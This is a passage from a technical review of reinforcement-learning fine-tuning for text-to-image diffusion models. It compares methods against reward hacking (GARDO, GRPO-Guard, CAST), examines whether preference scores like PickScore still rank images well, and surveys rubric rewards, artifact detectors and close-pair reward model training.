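| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 |
| GenEval | No | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 |

Removing the division improved every preference score and barely lowered the training score. But it recovered only 40% of the loss in PickScore with the text reward and 29% with GenEval, and even less of the loss in HPSv3. He, Ye and colleagues conclude that the change helps but can't prevent reward hacking by itself.

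The result is weak evidence about nearly equal preference scores, because neither training reward was a preference model. It is also somewhat unclear what the runs compare. The paper's formula divides by the group's standard deviation, but the experiments follow Flow-GRPO's setup. If the experiments kept the batch-level scaling in Flow-GRPO's code, removing the division mainly changed the overall size of the updates.

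### Penalizing suspicious images

GARDO's main idea is to apply the KL penalty only to images whose training score looks too good. It compares the training reward $\tilde R$ with $K$ other reward models $\hat R_n$:

$$U(x^i) = w\big(\tilde R(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x^i)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the share of images in the batch that image $i$ outscores. He, Ye and colleagues use ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic score as the other two models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 30% and 40% on the other two, has a $U$ of 0.60. GARDO penalizes only roughly the 10% of images with the highest $U$.

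The penalized images that He, Ye and colleagues show have high training scores and very low scores from the other models. SLAS would give such images some of the largest advantages. We can't tell from these examples how common such images are, because GARDO selects images whose scores disagree.

GARDO also periodically resets the reference generator to the current one so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. A third component multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the vision model DINOv3. This gives near-identical images less weight, regardless of the gap between their scores.

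With the GenEval reward, the full method and ordinary GRPO both reached a training score of 0.95, but the full method scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.73 for GRPO. Training with a uniform KL penalty and without the division kept HPSv3 higher, at 10.17, but reached only 0.81 on GenEval after the same number of steps.

The method can detect a bias only if the other reward models don't share it. If the training reward and the aesthetic score both favour saturated colours, a saturated image will rank high on both, and the method may not penalise it. ImageReward and the aesthetic score are also poor measures of GARDO's success, because the method uses them during training.

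### Repairing the clipping

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, leave the advantages alone and correct a fault in GRPO's clipping. Clipping hardly ever limits the updates for images with positive advantages. If training has moved the mean of the step's distribution by $\Delta\mu$, the logarithm of the probability ratio is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

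The first term is never positive, and the second is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the ratio tends to fall below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$. In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, and large numbers fell below the lower limit only at the last denoising step.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which leaves $-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$. The same limits then work in both directions and at all noise levels. The method also divides each step's contribution by the step's length, so long steps don't dominate. This reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest gradient across steps from about 20 to about 2.5. In the same comparison, the reweighting in TempFlow-GRPO (He et al.) sped up training but led to reward hacking sooner.

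To measure image quality, Wang, Liang and colleagues averaged HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, with the untuned generator set to 1.

| Generator and training reward | Training score, ordinary | Training score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, ordinary | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
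| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In each row, the two methods reached nearly the same training score after the same number of steps, but GRPO-Guard had better image quality. This is further evidence that restraining updates can do more than delay reward hacking. In a human evaluation with 100 pairs each for the GenEval and text tasks, participants also preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality. However, GRPO-Guard used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

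With PickScore as the reward, ordinary training raised the average to 1.16, but the generator produced almost the same face from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies. GRPO-Guard's images had more varied faces and more realistic bodies, though its average was only slightly higher.

Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. Corrected clipping limits how far an update can go, whether or not the score gap behind it is real.

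The two teams' results can be roughly compared because both trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering and GenEval and measured PickScore, which neither used as a reward in those runs. Their scores for the untuned model differ, so the change within each row is more informative than the absolute score.

| Method and training reward | PickScore, untuned | After ordinary training | With the method |
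|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO, GenEval | 22.40 | 21.92 | 22.34 |
| GRPO-Guard, GenEval | 21.5 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| GARDO, text | 22.40 | 21.82 | 22.41 |
| GRPO-Guard, text | 21.5 | 20.8 | 21.3 |

GARDO prevented nearly all of the drop in PickScore, while GRPO-Guard prevented about half of it with GenEval and 70% with the text task. Unlike GRPO-Guard, GARDO has to run two additional reward models. The two methods could be combined, since a KL penalty and corrected clipping don't conflict. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports that with a KL penalty on the text task, the corrected version still learned faster than Flow-GRPO and kept better image quality. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution that the gains from such methods depend on careful calibration.

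### Slower learning from close scores

Dropping the division has a cost that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied in language models. They prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the model is likely to produce, even if it ranks all of them correctly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

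$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores for a prompt}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If all gaps become ten times smaller, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of 4.6. A less accurate reward model can therefore be better for training if it gives the outputs more widely separated scores. The proof assumes exact gradients and the way language models assign probabilities to words, so the exponent may not hold for image generators. The basic effect still holds for them, because without the division, the gradient for a prompt shrinks in proportion to its score gaps.

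Batch-level scaling makes up for a reward model whose scores are close together on every prompt. It doesn't help individual prompts whose score gaps are much smaller than the rest, and SLAS slows learning on those prompts further. The slowdown is desirable when the images are equally good, but not when the reward model gives similar scores to images of different quality.

Outside image generation, removing the normalization can also make training fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With normalization, 76.3% of answers had the correct format. Without it, none did, although the accuracy of the calls barely changed. Image generators trained on several rewards could have a similar problem if one reward varies much more than the others.

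*GenRM-Flow* (2026) reports that training a video generator on raw rewards for each denoising step collapsed within about 250 steps, while two forms of normalization within the group kept it stable. Both also removed differences in average reward between prompts, so those differences may have caused the collapse, rather than the lack of division. A more limited change is to ignore only the smallest gaps, as Yu and Lu do in CAST for differences below the scorer's numerical resolution.

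## Preference scores on stronger image generators

Giving small score gaps less weight doesn't help if almost every gap is small. Yu and Lu argue that PickScore is now saturated on the strongest open generators, meaning that nearly all their images get high scores that lie close together. Their method, CAST (Causal Advantage-Structured Training), replaces the preference score with separate checks of each fact in the prompt, and it made two strong generators follow prompts better. Their case against PickScore is less solid, because they measured how much the scores vary over a whole collection of images, whereas GRPO depends on how well the scores rank the images for one prompt.

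### PickScore and GenEval 2 on the same images

Yu and Lu collected 307,772 images from four recent generators: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage. They scored the images with PickScore and GenEval 2, a benchmark that checks whether an image shows what its prompt describes.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, built 800 prompts from templates, each with three to ten facts to check. "Three pink pigs", for example, states an object, a colour and a count. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answers one question per fact, and the score for a fact is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The image's score is the average over its $N$ facts:

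$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(a_k \mid x, q_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the question about fact $k$ and $a_k$ the correct answer. A stricter version uses the geometric mean, which drops sharply when a single fact is wrong. Yu and Lu use the arithmetic mean as a training reward, and their benchmark averages are also at the level typical of that version.

The table gives the range across the four generators. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

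| | PickScore | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.887–0.907 | 0.734–0.829 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.045–0.048 | 0.177–0.225 |

From these figures, Yu and Lu conclude that preference models are ineffective for estimating advantages on strong generators.

### What the narrow spread means

These PickScores are probably the larger values divided by 26. They can exceed 1, so 0.9 is not near a maximum. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes the reward as unbounded and reports an average of 24.02 after Flow-GRPO training, which is 0.92 on this scale. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards, including PickScore. The model's average PickScore rose from 0.790 to 0.911, which is higher than the average for any of the four recent generators, though the prompts were different.

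The coefficient of variation is also a poor way to compare the two scores, because it depends on where a scale starts. Subtracting 0.8 from every PickScore would not change any ranking, advantage or predicted preference, but it would raise the coefficient of variation to between 0.4 and 0.5, about twice that of GenEval 2.

The standard deviation is more informative. It is between 0.040 and 0.044 here, or about 1.1 points on the larger PickScore scale. When two images' scores differ by that much, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 75% of the time, so the differences are not negligible. *λ-Controlled GRPO* reports standard deviations of 0.056 and 0.057 for two tuned versions of the older Stable Diffusion 3.5. The spread seems to be about a quarter smaller on the recent generators, although the prompts differ here too.

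These standard deviations don't measure how much scores vary within a GRPO group. Each one covers a generator's images for many prompts, and some prompts get higher PickScores than others regardless of the image. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which removes those differences. If differences between prompts account for three quarters of the variance, the typical standard deviation within a prompt is half as large, about 0.54 points, and the predicted preference falls to 63%. If they account for nearly all of it, PickScore barely separates the images for a prompt. The same caution applies to GenEval 2, because prompts with ten facts are much harder than prompts with three.

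Even a very small spread in scores within each prompt would not by itself remove the training signal, because GRPO rescales the gaps between scores. Training suffers when those gaps no longer reflect quality, which can't be determined from their size.

### Rankings of images for the same prompt

Yu and Lu also made one comparison within prompts. They paired images generated for the same prompt and checked whether PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked them in the same order. The two agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, where chance is 50%. If both scores followed a normal distribution, the agreement rate would be

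$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

with $\rho$ the correlation between them within a prompt. The observed rates correspond to correlations of only 0.08 to 0.21.

Such weak correlations suggest that training on PickScore would do little to correct a wrong count or a misplaced object. PickScore may still rank images well by human preference, the standard it is meant to meet, since an image with two cows instead of three may be the more attractive one. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore "tracks aesthetic appeal far more than fine-grained prompt fidelity", partly because its annotators made open-ended judgments and partly because CLIP models handle compositions poorly.

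Errors in GenEval 2 also lower the agreement. Two images that both show everything in the prompt may score 0.991 and 0.994, and which one scores higher is meaningless. If a fifth of the pairs were near-ties like this, and agreement on them were 50% by chance, a measured agreement of 56.7% would correspond to 58.4% on the remaining pairs.

GenEval 2 matches human judgement well overall. Kamath and colleagues had people check the facts in images from eight generators. An image that people judged fully correct scored higher than an incorrect one 93.0% of the time with the arithmetic mean and 94.5% with the geometric mean. But these comparisons mix prompts of very different difficulty. FLUX.1-dev, for example, got 48% of prompts with three facts fully right and none of those with ten. A score that reflected only prompt difficulty would therefore do well above chance. Nobody has reported how well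 GenEval 2 or PickScore ranks similar images for one prompt.

### Accuracy on images from recent generators

Yu and Lu did not collect the human choices that would settle whether PickScore still works on strong generators. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides some, with 1,000 expert-annotated text-to-image pairs from state-of-the-art systems. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares accuracy on these pairs and on HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3. All figures are percentages.

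| Model | HPDv3 | *Multimodal RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.1 |

PickScore's 58.6% accuracy is low, though clearly above chance, since the standard error is about 1.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicts the experts' choices three quarters of the time, so the images differ enough to rank, and PickScore and HPSv3 miss differences that people see. HPSv3's accuracy drops by almost 17 points between the two test sets while Gemini's drops by 1.5, so part of HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 probably comes from training on similar data.

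These results support Yu and Lu's doubts about preference models better than the spread of scores does. They suggest that the models rank images inaccurately, which rescaling the scores can't fix. The image pairs may still be easier to tell apart than those in fine-tuning.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model CAST uses to check facts, does no better than PickScore on this test. But here it had to pick the better image overall, which is harder than answering a narrow question such as how many cows an image shows.

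### Separate advantages for each fact

CAST keeps the answers to those narrow questions separate. One of Yu and Lu's example prompts, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", contains seven facts: two objects, two attributes, two counts and a spatial relation. Suppose image A shows four bicycles but only two cows, image B shows three bicycles and three cows, and everything else is correct. Each image gets six of the seven facts right. If the reward is the average, the images tie and the generator learns nothing from comparing them.

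CAST instead applies GRPO's advantage formula to the scores for each fact separately, so image $i$ gets an advantage $\hat A_k^{i}$ for each fact $k$. If the group contains only A and B, A gets an advantage of 1 for the number of bicycles and −1 for the number of cows, and B gets the opposite. Both images get an advantage of zero for the other five facts.

The method then works out where in the image each fact belongs. It gives Qwen3-VL-8B the image and supplies the prompt as if the model had written it as a description. For the words that state a fact, it reads off the model's attention, which shows how strongly those words draw on each part of the image. Scaled to average 1 over the image, this gives a map $w_k$. The weight of image patch $p$ in the update is the sum over all facts,

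$$M_p^{i} = \sum_{k} \hat A_k^{i}\,w_{k,p}^{i},$$

limited to between −5 and 5.

Suppose the map for the number of bicycles is 2.5 in the quarter of image A with the bicycles and 0.5 elsewhere, and the map for the number of cows has the same values in the quarter with the cows and elsewhere. The patches with the bicycles then get a weight of $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$, those with the cows get −2, and the background gets 0. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the bicycles more probable and those that produced the cows less probable. This is possible because the probability of an SDE step is a product of separate factors for the patches. The generator still processes the image as a whole, so an update aimed at the cows can also affect the rest of the picture.

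When the scores for a fact differ by less than the checker's numerical resolution, CAST sets the advantages for that fact to zero. This removes differences caused by rounding, but the threshold is so low that CAST can still produce illusory advantages for individual facts. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If four images scored 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for white bicycles, the gaps would exceed a threshold of that size, and the advantages would run from −1.34 to 1.34 even though all the bicycles are almost certainly white.

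### When the layout forms

Yu and Lu inject noise only while the image's layout is still forming. To find this period, they predicted the finished image from the partly denoised sample at every step and measured the prediction's CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity rose steeply and then levelled off. The curve bent 11% of the way through denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev.

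CLIP is close to chance at judging spatial relations, so the bend is better evidence of when the objects become recognizable than of when their arrangement is final. In a second analysis, on ten hard prompts, Yu and Lu compared activity inside FLUX.2-dev when the image showed a fact correctly and when it didn't. Of the four steps they examined, the difference was largest at step 3 of 50 for spatial relations and at step 7 for counts. For attributes, it was widespread from step 7 onward, so colours and materials may take shape later than the layout.

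In training, CAST uses SDE sampling for two consecutive steps, drawn from the first 11 of 50 steps for FLUX.2-dev and from steps 2 to 7 for Qwen-Image-2512. The Flow-GRPO runs used the same range for each model, so the timing can't explain CAST's lead over them. The timing's benefit wasn't tested separately.

Adding noise only in the early denoising steps also suits some rewards better than others. Chen and colleagues added different amounts of noise to finished images, had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium denoise each one 16 times, and tracked how the expected reward changed with the noise level. GenEval's reward depended mostly on the early steps. PickScore and LAION's aesthetic score depended about equally on steps throughout denoising, so early noise alone explores only part of what they measure.

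### Gains over a single reward

Yu and Lu trained FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 on 128 prompts with 16 images each. One Flow-GRPO run used LAION's aesthetic score as its reward, and another used the average of the fact scores. They measured overall quality with Qwen-Image-Bench, a separate benchmark with 1,000 prompts.

| Generator and test | Untuned | Flow-GRPO, aesthetic score | Flow-GRPO, average of facts | CAST |
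|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, GenEval 2 | 83.16 | 81.85 | 84.54 | 85.95 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, GenEval 2 | 78.02 | 77.90 | 79.59 | 80.81 |
| FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-Bench | 52.84 | 53.34 | 52.73 | 53.44 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, Qwen-Image-Bench | 50.68 | 50.11 | 50.70 | 51.32 |

CAST gained 2.79 points on GenEval 2 with both generators, about twice as much as Flow-GRPO with the averaged facts, and added under 2% to computing time. Most of the improvement on Qwen-Image-2512 was in counting, where the score rose from 67.1 to 72.4. The score for positions rose by less than a point.

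Only the aesthetic run used a reward for general appeal. No run used PickScore, so the experiments don't show that training on PickScore fails on these generators.

Yu and Lu put more emphasis on 50 hard prompts, where CAST's gain was 1.93 times that of Flow-GRPO with averaged facts on FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times on Qwen-Image-2512. To choose these prompts, they generated 64 images per prompt with the untuned FLUX.2-dev, kept the 100 prompts with the most variable scores, and then took the 50 of those with the lowest averages. This selection favours prompts that the generator sometimes gets right, which are the ones reinforcement learning can learn most from. The ratios are also imprecise, because the untuned generators' averages on these prompts had standard deviations of 1.90 and 1.56 points between sets of random seeds, and dividing one modest gain by another magnifies such variation.

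Yu and Lu also tested parts of the method separately on FLUX.2-dev. The model scored 85.12 on GenEval 2 with separate advantages but no maps, and 84.91 with maps but a single advantage per image. When they kept the separate advantages but assigned the maps to the wrong facts, it scored 85.00, almost a point below full CAST. The location of each fact therefore seems to matter, although each variant had only one training run.

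Overall quality rose by about 0.6 points on both generators. On FLUX.2-dev, CAST and the aesthetic run scored almost the same. Training on facts can also make images less appealing. When Chen and colleagues added GenEval to three other rewards, the average HPSv3 score fell from 9.19 before training to 8.02 after it. When they gave each reward more weight at the steps where it was most informative, the score fell only to 8.58. CAST trained for only 128 updates, which may have been too few for a similar drop to appear.

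### When the checker becomes the target

Qwen3-VL-8B supplied CAST's training reward and also scored the GenEval 2 test, so its errors carried over from training to the test even though the test prompts were new. For example, if it tends to miscount overlapping animals, the generator can raise both its reward and its test score by spacing animals apart, without getting better at drawing the right number.

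Those errors can be large. For actions such as "chasing", Kamath and colleagues found that four strong generators averaged 31.4 when scored by the checker and 65.0 when scored by people. CAST's training prompts link objects through spatial relations, so this particular error probably had little effect on training.

Checkers also become less accurate as generators change. The original GenEval relies on an object detector trained on ordinary photographs. Its scores were within about three points of human judgement for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but 10.1 points too low for FLUX.1-dev and 17.7 too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In one image, the detector classified a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird. Several of the GenEval gains in the GRPO experiments on FLUX.1-dev were only two or three points, which is small compared with the 10.1-point error. Scoring each fact separately remained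 more accurate on generators newer than the checker, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it may also become less accurate over a longer period.

A second checker would reveal errors specific to Qwen3-VL-8B. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses one to test its own method, asking the same GenEval 2 questions of InternVL3.5-38B, a larger model from another family. Two vision-language models may still make the same errors, so the most useful evidence for CAST would come from people answering the same questions about images made before and after training, without knowing which were which.

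## Rubrics, artifact detectors and reward models trained on close pairs

CAST replaces the preference score with separate checks of each fact in the prompt. Other researchers keep the score and add checks to limit the damage it can do. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines a preference reward with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a vision-language model checks one by one. Training FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone left it about as good as before, but training it on the full combination produced a model that won about two thirds of comparisons with the untuned one.

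### A preference reward with three safeguards

The preference reward is a new model trained on votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare images without knowing which generators made them. Ban and colleagues used about five million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They added an output layer to the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They varied each training image's colours slightly and added faint random noise so that the score would depend less on such details. As in earlier datasets, most votes presumably compare images from two different generators.

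A second reward measures whether the image shows what the prompt requests. Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 training prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for every image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. If a prompt asks for a symmetrical mandala and the image has no mandala, the question about its symmetry automatically counts as "no".

A generator can satisfy this reward by adding clutter that makes the requested objects easier to recognize. A third reward therefore penalizes unwanted content, but only for the 31% of prompts that a language model classified as strict, such as a request for a spaceship "with no background". In a check on 400 prompts, two of the researchers agreed with the language model's labels 89.5% of the time.

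The last safeguard targets reward hacking that Ban and colleagues had already observed. They examined 205 failures of a generator trained on the first three rewards and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photorealism in place of a requested drawing style. When a detector finds one of these faults, it cancels any positive preference reward:

$$\bar z_i = z_i - v_i \max(z_i, 0).$$

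Here $z_i$ is the preference score after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and $v_i$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text and a $z_i$ of 1.5, its reward drops to 0. An image without faults gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn reward just by avoiding faults the detectors would find.

However, the formula's veto changes nothing if all the images for a prompt score below the batch mean, so an image with garbled text can still get the highest reward in its group. Because scores aren't comparable across prompts, this could happen even when the images are good.

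The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the three parts. Training then scales the differences within each group by the batch's standard deviation, not the group's.

### What each part added

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, using 24 images per prompt and either the Arena model or PickScore as the preference reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared the tuned and untuned generators on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the tuned generator's win rate in percent for each preference reward.

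| Rewards in training | Arena, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena, GPT | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Also unwanted content, all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| Also unwanted content, strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| The same with the veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
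| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

The 95% intervals are about ±2.5 points. With the preference reward alone, the score kept rising while the images included less and less of what the prompts requested. The reward for requested content did even worse alone, at 36.6% with Gemini as the judge, but adding it to the preference reward produced one of the largest gains in the table.

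The new Arena model is not clearly better than PickScore. With Gemini as the judge, the Arena runs won in every row, but with GPT-5.4 as the judge, PickScore won in four of six, including the final one. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini's judgments on these prompts to choose each run's best checkpoint, which slightly inflates the Gemini results. On 791 other prompts, the final generator's win rate with Gemini as the judge was 60.1%.

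More votes helped the Arena model. With the first three rewards, the win rate was 53.7% when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. The experiment varied the number of votes but not the similarity of the pairs, so it doesn't show whether the model became better at ranking close images.

The veto changed which comparisons the generator won but did not raise its overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with the veto and 3% without it. The two generators lost to the untuned one on mostly different prompts, which may be why averaging their weights worked well. When the detectors instead added a reward for images without faults, the win rates fell to 52.6% with the Arena model and 41.9% with PickScore.

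People judged only some of these versions. On the live Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 with the first three rewards and to 1,202 with the averaged weights. The 69-point gain corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60% against the untuned generator. The last 12 points are within the final version's margin of error of about 13 points. Arena users did not rate a generator trained on the preference reward alone, so the evidence that this reward needs safeguards comes from the two AI judges.

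The safeguards mattered even more for Ideogram 4, a stronger generator. When it was trained with only a preference reward and a reward for correct text, its win rate, as judged by Gemini, fell to 26.6% with the Arena model as the preference reward and 33.4% with PickScore. Adding the rewards for requested and unwanted content raised these rates to 55.3% and 53.7%. On the leaderboard, the Arena score rose by 20 points.

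### A detector for visual artifacts

Ban and colleagues designed their detectors after seeing how one generator exploited its rewards. Hong and colleagues had earlier compared the effects of different types of reward by fine-tuning Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards.

HPSv2 again led to oversaturated colours. The object detector Grounding DINO led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, as did a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave more moderate results, but the images were still saturated. Structural artifacts, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head, appeared with all four rewards.

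Existing reward models often miss such flaws. Hong and colleagues collected 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and flawed images. Counting ties as half, HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, UnifiedReward in 65% and ImageReward in 68%. LAION's aesthetic score did so in 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses as an extra reward the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artifacts. They used a program to repeatedly rewrite the question to improve the answers on about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, but they don't describe a separate test set, so this figure may be too high.

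Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 during training made the images more realistic. On WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the larger Janus-Pro model scored 0.547 for realism before training, 0.475 after training on HPSv2 alone and 0.661 after training on both. Its aesthetic score was lower with both rewards (0.582) than with HPSv2 alone (0.653), which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

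An added reward for clean images helped here but hurt in the experiments on FLUX.2-dev. ArtifactReward covers a wide range of flaws and returns a probability, while the detectors of Ban and colleagues look for two specific faults and return yes or no. Hong and colleagues did not try a veto, so we don't know whether it would have worked better for them too.

### Rules learned from human choices

Developers don't have to write rubrics by hand. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learned a fixed set of rules from only 256 pairs of images with human choices. Gemini 3 Flash first explains why people chose one image over the other and turns the explanations into general rules, such as "avoid random artifacts or floating lines". A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then estimates the probability $s_j(x,c)$ that image $x$ satisfies rule $j$ for prompt $c$. The reward is a weighted sum,

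$$r(x,c) = \sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,c).$$

A logistic regression chooses the weights $w_j$ that best predict the human choices, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights. It then finds pairs that these rules rank wrongly, has Gemini explain what the rules missed, and adds new rules. Kao and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds, with 16 misranked pairs per round.

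The rules were tested on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Without rules, Qwen3-VL-8B gave both images the same score in about 63% of pairs, and its accuracy was 58.0%, counting each tie as half correct. Rules learned from HPSv3's training data raised its accuracy to 62.5%. Choosing misranked pairs for the later rounds, rather than random ones, accounted for one point of the gain, or 1.6 points when the rules came from PickScore's data. Both differences are small for a test of this size.

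Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using either the rules or an existing reward model. Thirty people each picked the best of four images for 20 prompts. They chose the image from the generator trained on the learned rules 44.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is probably too narrow, because all 600 votes concern the same 20 prompts.

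### A checklist written for each image

The Thinking Reward Model of Bai and colleagues writes a new checklist for each image instead of applying fixed rules. It lists 8 to 14 criteria for the prompt and image, marks each as met or not, summarizes the results and gives a score from 0 to 10. Bai and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to do this on about 48,000 examples of generated and edited images. AI models produced the checklists and scores for these examples, and experts corrected them.

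Bai and colleagues then trained the model on about 4,000 image pairs that ranged from easy to hard to compare. The model scores each image in a pair eight times without seeing the other. A score for the better image earns a reward if it is above the worse image's average by more than a set margin, which is 5% of the scale for generated images. A score for the worse image earns a reward if it is below the better image's average by more than that margin. When Bai and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry reward instead, the scores drifted toward the ends of the scale, because widening the gap always increased the reward, even when the order was already right.

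On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the original Qwen3.5-9B gave tied scores to 56.6% of pairs, and the finished model to 20.7%. With ties counted as half correct, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 62.8% after the first stage and to 63.9% after the second. Bai and colleagues emphasize accuracy without ties more, and by that measure the second stage added 2.1 points rather than 1.1. Fine-tuning with the finished model as the reward raised GenEval accuracy from 66% to 72% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 66% to 73% for FLUX.1-dev.

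### Why a wide spread is not discrimination

Several of these studies use the spread of scores within a group to judge a reward model, but they interpret it in conflicting ways. Kao and colleagues found very little spread in PickScore's scores during fine-tuning and concluded that the model was insensitive. They interpreted the wide spread of HPSv3's scores as noise, but counted the low spread of their own reward as an advantage. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, consider it useful when scores stay spread out late in training.

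The spread of a scorer's outputs doesn't show how accurately it ranks images. A scorer that assigns random numbers can have any spread, but it ranks only half of all pairs correctly. A scorer whose output is exactly one thousandth of an image's true quality has a tiny spread and ranks every pair correctly. GRPO rescales the scores, so both scorers produce advantages of the same overall size. We can only tell which one is accurate by comparing their scores with human judgements or some other standard of quality.

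On Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs, HPSv2 never gave both images the same score, but it was right on only 108 of 202 pairs. UnifiedReward tied on 92 pairs and was right on 86 of the other 110, or 78%, nearly as often as the dedicated detector. Those 110 pairs may have been easier, but UnifiedReward's main weakness here was that it often scored both images the same, whereas HPSv2 gave them clearly different scores that had little to do with the flaws.

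*HPSv3++* (2026) trains a reward model to spread its scores. During fine-tuning, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while the new model's rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The paper presents the wider spread as better discrimination, but it also notes that the images became more alike during fine-tuning, so an accurate scorer could reasonably give them closer scores. The new model also receives the training iteration as an input, so it could simply stretch its scores as training goes on.

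An experiment in the same paper supports this doubt. When the model was trained to widen the spread of its scores, its accuracy on human choices stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. Training it to narrow the spread lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

### How close pairs get their labels

Training on close pairs requires a way to find them and a way to decide which image is better. Bai and colleagues measure difficulty by the score gap from their own model after its first training stage, counting pairs with a large gap as easy and those with a small gap as hard. If the model scores saturated colours too highly, two equally good images may count as an easy pair because one is more vivid. If it doesn't penalise extra fingers, a pair may count as hard even though one image is obviously flawed.

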